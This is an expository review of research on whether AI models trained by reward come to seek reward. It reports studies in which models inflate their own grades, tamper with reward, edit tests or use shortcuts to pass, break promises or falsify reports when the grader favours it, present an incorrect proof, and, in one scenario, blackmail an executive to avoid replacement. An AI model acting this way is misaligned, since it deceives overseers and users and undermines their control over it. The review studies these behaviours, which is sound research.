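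The models learned much the same thing. When Llama graded its own summaries to set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. When only the outside check set the reward, quality was about 0.20. Llama's self-grades exceeded true quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, which the models may have picked up from human text. Control over the reward accounts for the other 0.37. Inflation was much smaller on the film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart there.

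This supports the selection argument, since training reinforced the tampering and stopped rewarding the work. It is weaker evidence that the models wanted high grades. It also can't show whether they would have stopped answering, because the procedure required an answer every time. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while overrating itself, so an inflated grade did not prevent good work.

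Grading was part of the task, so the models did not have to discover the shortcut. Older work suggests that models that learn to exploit rewards can also take new shortcuts. Metoyer, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward.

### Whether training makes a model follow its grader

A model could inflate its grades out of habit without caring about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking more directly by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and measuring how its behaviour changed.

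The researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers about what graders and users prefer. One set might say that graders reward one way of writing a list in Python and that users prefer another. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers chose this method because a capable model may recognise the test if it is simply told what the grader wants. When they gave GPT-5.5 a prompt that set a grader's preference against a user's, it treated the contrast as a test and followed the user.

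A model that learns what graders like might assume that users like it too. To deal with this, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then compared how often the two copies used a given style:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the style and users do not) − logit(rate when users want it and the grader does not)

The logit of a rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the rates are 80% and 20%, the gap between their logits is 1.39 − (−1.39), or about 2.8, which means the model is following the grader. A gap of zero means it favours neither side.

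To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, except that the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks.

The researchers then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single capability-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed much less across versions when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. Later versions had therefore not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

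Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
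|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader wanted the task finished as it had before seeing any documents. When it learned instead that the grader wanted honesty, it became more honest than the early version. Its honesty depended on what it thought would score well. The researchers found the same pattern in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports.

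Imitation can't easily explain the change, because both versions had learned from the same human text before this training began. The researchers also considered whether later versions were just better at absorbing the documents or had more time to recall them while reasoning, but concluded that neither explanation was adequate.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests that scored them. On one coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that had learned to cheat.

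These results support the prediction that an agent trained by reward will pursue reward, and they count against the idea that reward shapes behaviour without becoming one of the model's aims. But the o3 versions earned their score by doing what they thought the grader wanted, and they were not offered a way to set it themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would do so if they could, or whether a guaranteed high score would satisfy them, as Redwood hopes in its satiation proposal. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants a good score for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

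The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the test of Olmo 3 showed no such growth. But there are signs of similar behaviour in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

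### Desperation and cheating

Even if a model has learned to seek reward, something has to move it from one step to the next. In Hull's theory, drive does this. Researchers at Anthropic found a signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that partly resembles a drive.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short stories about characters feeling a given emotion, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result for each emotion was a direction, a pattern of activity that grows stronger when the emotion is relevant. For example, the "afraid" direction was more active when a user reported taking a more dangerous dose of a painkiller.

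Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. One required it to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Activity along the "desperate" direction started low, rose after each failure and spiked when the model reasoned about cheating. The model found a mathematical property that all the test lists shared and used a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The activity subsided once the shortcut passed the tests.

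The researchers then strengthened or weakened these directions, which is called steering. Strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often on such tasks, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about an executive. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of attempts without steering, more often when the researchers strengthened "desperate", and less often when they strengthened "calm". The directions therefore influence what the model does.

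### Relief, or another way to reach the goal

These results do not establish that the model cheats to relieve its desperation. Its "desperate" activity does rise under pressure, make a shortcut more likely, and fall when the shortcut works. But passing the tests was also what the task appeared to require. A model that wanted only to pass, and had no interest in relief, might cheat in the same circumstances, and its "desperate" activity might fall because the problem was over.

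To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the model a way to lower the signal without passing the tests. A model that wanted relief should take this option and stop trying to cheat, while one that wanted to pass should ignore it or keep looking for a solution after taking it. In Anthropic's experiments, the researchers calmed the model themselves. The model had no control over either direction and never chose between calm and success, so the experiments don't show whether it would quiet its own goal.

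Calming the model made it less likely to take a harmful shortcut, as Hull would have expected if drive energised the cheating. But in Hull's theory drive energises every response, so calming should also have weakened the model's honest efforts. His theory would fit poorly if the calm model kept looking for a proper solution. If it stopped trying, that would be some evidence for the go-quiet hypothesis.

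The signal also lacks some features of a drive such as hunger, which persists whether or not an animal is thinking about food. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, which may belong to a user or a fictional character. They found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's own mood. The "desperate" activity builds up, perhaps because the model can refer back to its failures in the transcript. If so, deleting the transcript would also remove the build-up.

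The result of another of their experiments is closer to incentive theory than to drive reduction. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points. If two activities had started with equal ratings, the model would then choose the steered one about 77% of the time. Strengthening the "hostile" direction lowered ratings by 303 points. The steering made particular options more or less attractive, much as hunger makes food more attractive.

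Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the directions may reflect how the model represents its situation, such as having few options left, rather than emotions. People tend to describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction that researchers extracted from emotional stories would pick up part of this representation. On this view, activity along the "desperate" direction falls when the model finds a way forward because it is no longer in a situation that people would call desperate.

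Peiris discusses an episode from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had been asked to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" activity rose during the model's genuine attempts and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick. It rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" activity then increased as the model presented its incorrect proof. This looks a lot like signal relief, since the signal fell although the problem remained unsolved. But it would be evidence of relief-seeking only if the model had chosen the trick because it lowered the signal. The signal may have fallen simply because the model represented itself as having an answer.

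In the same report, strengthening a model's positive emotions made it take destructive actions more often in a set of tasks that allowed them, while strengthening negative emotions made it stop and think. These results complicate the idea that distress makes models misbehave. Peiris argues that representations of situations explain the results more easily than emotions do.

Peiris also points out that steering towards desperation increased cheating even when the model's writing stayed calm and methodical. This argument is weaker, because desperate people can also cheat calmly. A better test would check whether features inside the network that represent cheating become active before or after "desperate" activity rises.

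The directions probably come from human writing in either case. Claude learned from text in which desperate people cut corners, and it may do the same when it plays an assistant in a desperate position. Hong (2026) found similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from another company, although steering with them had different effects on behaviour. Anthropic's training is therefore unlikely to have created them, and human text is a more plausible source. Even if the pattern began as imitation, a model that has learned to act desperate can still do harm when it fails.

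### A reset button that changes nothing

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) came closer to giving language models a way to get relief. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. They also had a second tool, described as resetting their "internal processing state" and recommended for moments of strain. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. In a control condition, the second tool only checked the system's status.

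With every action, the model had to rate its discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Each model had ten runs in each condition.

| Model | Share of actions using the relief tool | Share of actions using the status tool | Average change in reported discomfort after the relief tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 32.2% | 10.0% | −1.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% | 2.0% | −1.48 |
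| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 2.2% | −1.52 |

Three of the models used the relief tool much more than the neutral one, and all four reported less discomfort afterwards. This fits the prediction that an agent facing an impossible task will take any relief available. But the models kept working. Apart from using the tools, they could only submit data, so the rest of their actions were submissions, which made up about two-thirds of Grok's total and at least 87% of each other model's. The instructions told them to continue until the task was complete, so the experiment doesn't show what a relieved model would do if it were free to stop.

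The models may have been following the instructions in the tool's description about when to use it, rather than seeking relief. The description also implied that the model should feel better afterwards. When Szeider kept the description but made the tool's reply neutral, reported discomfort still fell by 1.29 points, slightly more than the overall fall of 1.17 with the original tool. Two of the four models still showed the effect after being told that the soothing language was cosmetic and that they should report only on their progress.

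In a later talk, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) offers two readings of this result. The models may have produced text that suited a reset while nothing changed inside them. Or the description may have changed something inside them, which they reported accurately, as patients do when a placebo makes them feel better. In that case, the tool would be a real case of signal relief. The ratings fit both readings, but researchers with access to a model's internal activity could check whether activity along its "desperate" direction falls after it uses the tool.

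### Models with nothing to do

The go-quiet hypothesis is easier to test when a model has no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models from four companies three times each and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. The models could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered. Whenever a model finished a response, the software restarted it with its full history, for ten cycles per run.

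The models did not fall silent in any of the 18 runs. In seven runs the model set itself a project, in four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it turned to philosophy about its own nature. In one run, o3 studied how ants find their way and designed an algorithm in which a "negative pheromone" warns ants off bad routes. It wrote a simulation it could not run, then found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and called the failed prediction a fascinating result.

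On a strict reading of Hull, a model with no task and no needs should have done nothing. The models' activity fits the selection argument better, since they seem to have fallen back on habits from training. GPT-5 and o3 chose a project in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in every run. This consistency is less impressive because Szeider used settings that leave little room for chance in a model's choice of words.

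The instructions also encouraged activity. They described the model as an agent for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so writing a single line and stopping would have disobeyed them. Szeider thinks the behaviour most likely reflects human-written training text, which includes many descriptions of people using their free time to build things or wonder who they are. Imitation and training by reward would both lead to activity here, so the experiment can't distinguish their effects. Running the same test on one model before and after its training by reward might distinguish them.

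The one well-known case of models drifting towards silence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes experiments where two Claude models talked to each other freely. Although the drift resembles what the go-quiet hypothesis predicts, neither model had a goal whose pressure it could have relieved. Each was also responding mainly to the other's last message, so a small tendency to wind the conversation down could have grown with every exchange. Szeider's models worked alone and were told to explore, which may be enough to explain why they kept going.

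No model in Szeider's runs asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mild evidence against a general urge to secure a supply of anything, but these models had no reward to gain or lose and few means of acting on such an urge.

### Holding a quantity at its target

A model with a limited goal ought to stop when it has enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with simple text games modelled on how a body regulates itself. The model had to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each of 100 steps, it chose how much to add, if anything. It earned one point for every unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance.

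The researchers ran ten trials each with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Both models largely succeeded at regulating a single quantity. When it was too high, they waited for it to fall, as Keramati and Gutkin's agent would.

When the models had to keep two independent quantities near their targets, they often began well and then pushed one quantity far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini held both close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 too high. In another, its additions to the second quantity grew to over 300 per step, and the quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target. Near the end of that trial, it earned 325 points for an addition of 325 but received a penalty of about 110,000 points for the excess.

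GPT-4o mini did the opposite of going quiet, but it didn't seek reward successfully either, because it could see its losses and would have scored far better by doing nothing. Uncertainty, which explains the behavior of Bostrom's paperclip-maker, can't explain this result, because the model could see exactly how far it had overshot.

A related game had no upper limit. At each step, the model divided ten units between two totals. It earned less for each unit as a total grew, and it was penalized if the totals drifted apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing the units fairly evenly, but by the eleventh step it was giving all ten to one total, and it continued to the end. A hint that balance was necessary improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

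Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. One is that training by reward may have given the models a habit of maximising, which takes over when a task becomes confusing. Another is that the models may have been imitating themselves. Each prompt contained the whole history of the game, and language models are good at continuing patterns, so a few large additions in a row could make another more likely. Self-imitation would explain why the failures often followed a period of good play, and why some models settled into pointless cycles. In a game about harvesting a renewable resource, for example, GPT-4o mini repeatedly took two, three and then four units, even when the stock was full and it could have taken more.

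Both models are several generations old, and the researchers identified the failures by reading the logs, not by calculating how often they occurred. The results show that a language model can fail to stop at a target it plainly understands, but not how common this is in current models. Removing the history from the games would be a simple test of self-imitation, because the current state is enough to choose a good action. If the models then held both quantities steady, their runaway additions would have come from copying their own earlier moves.
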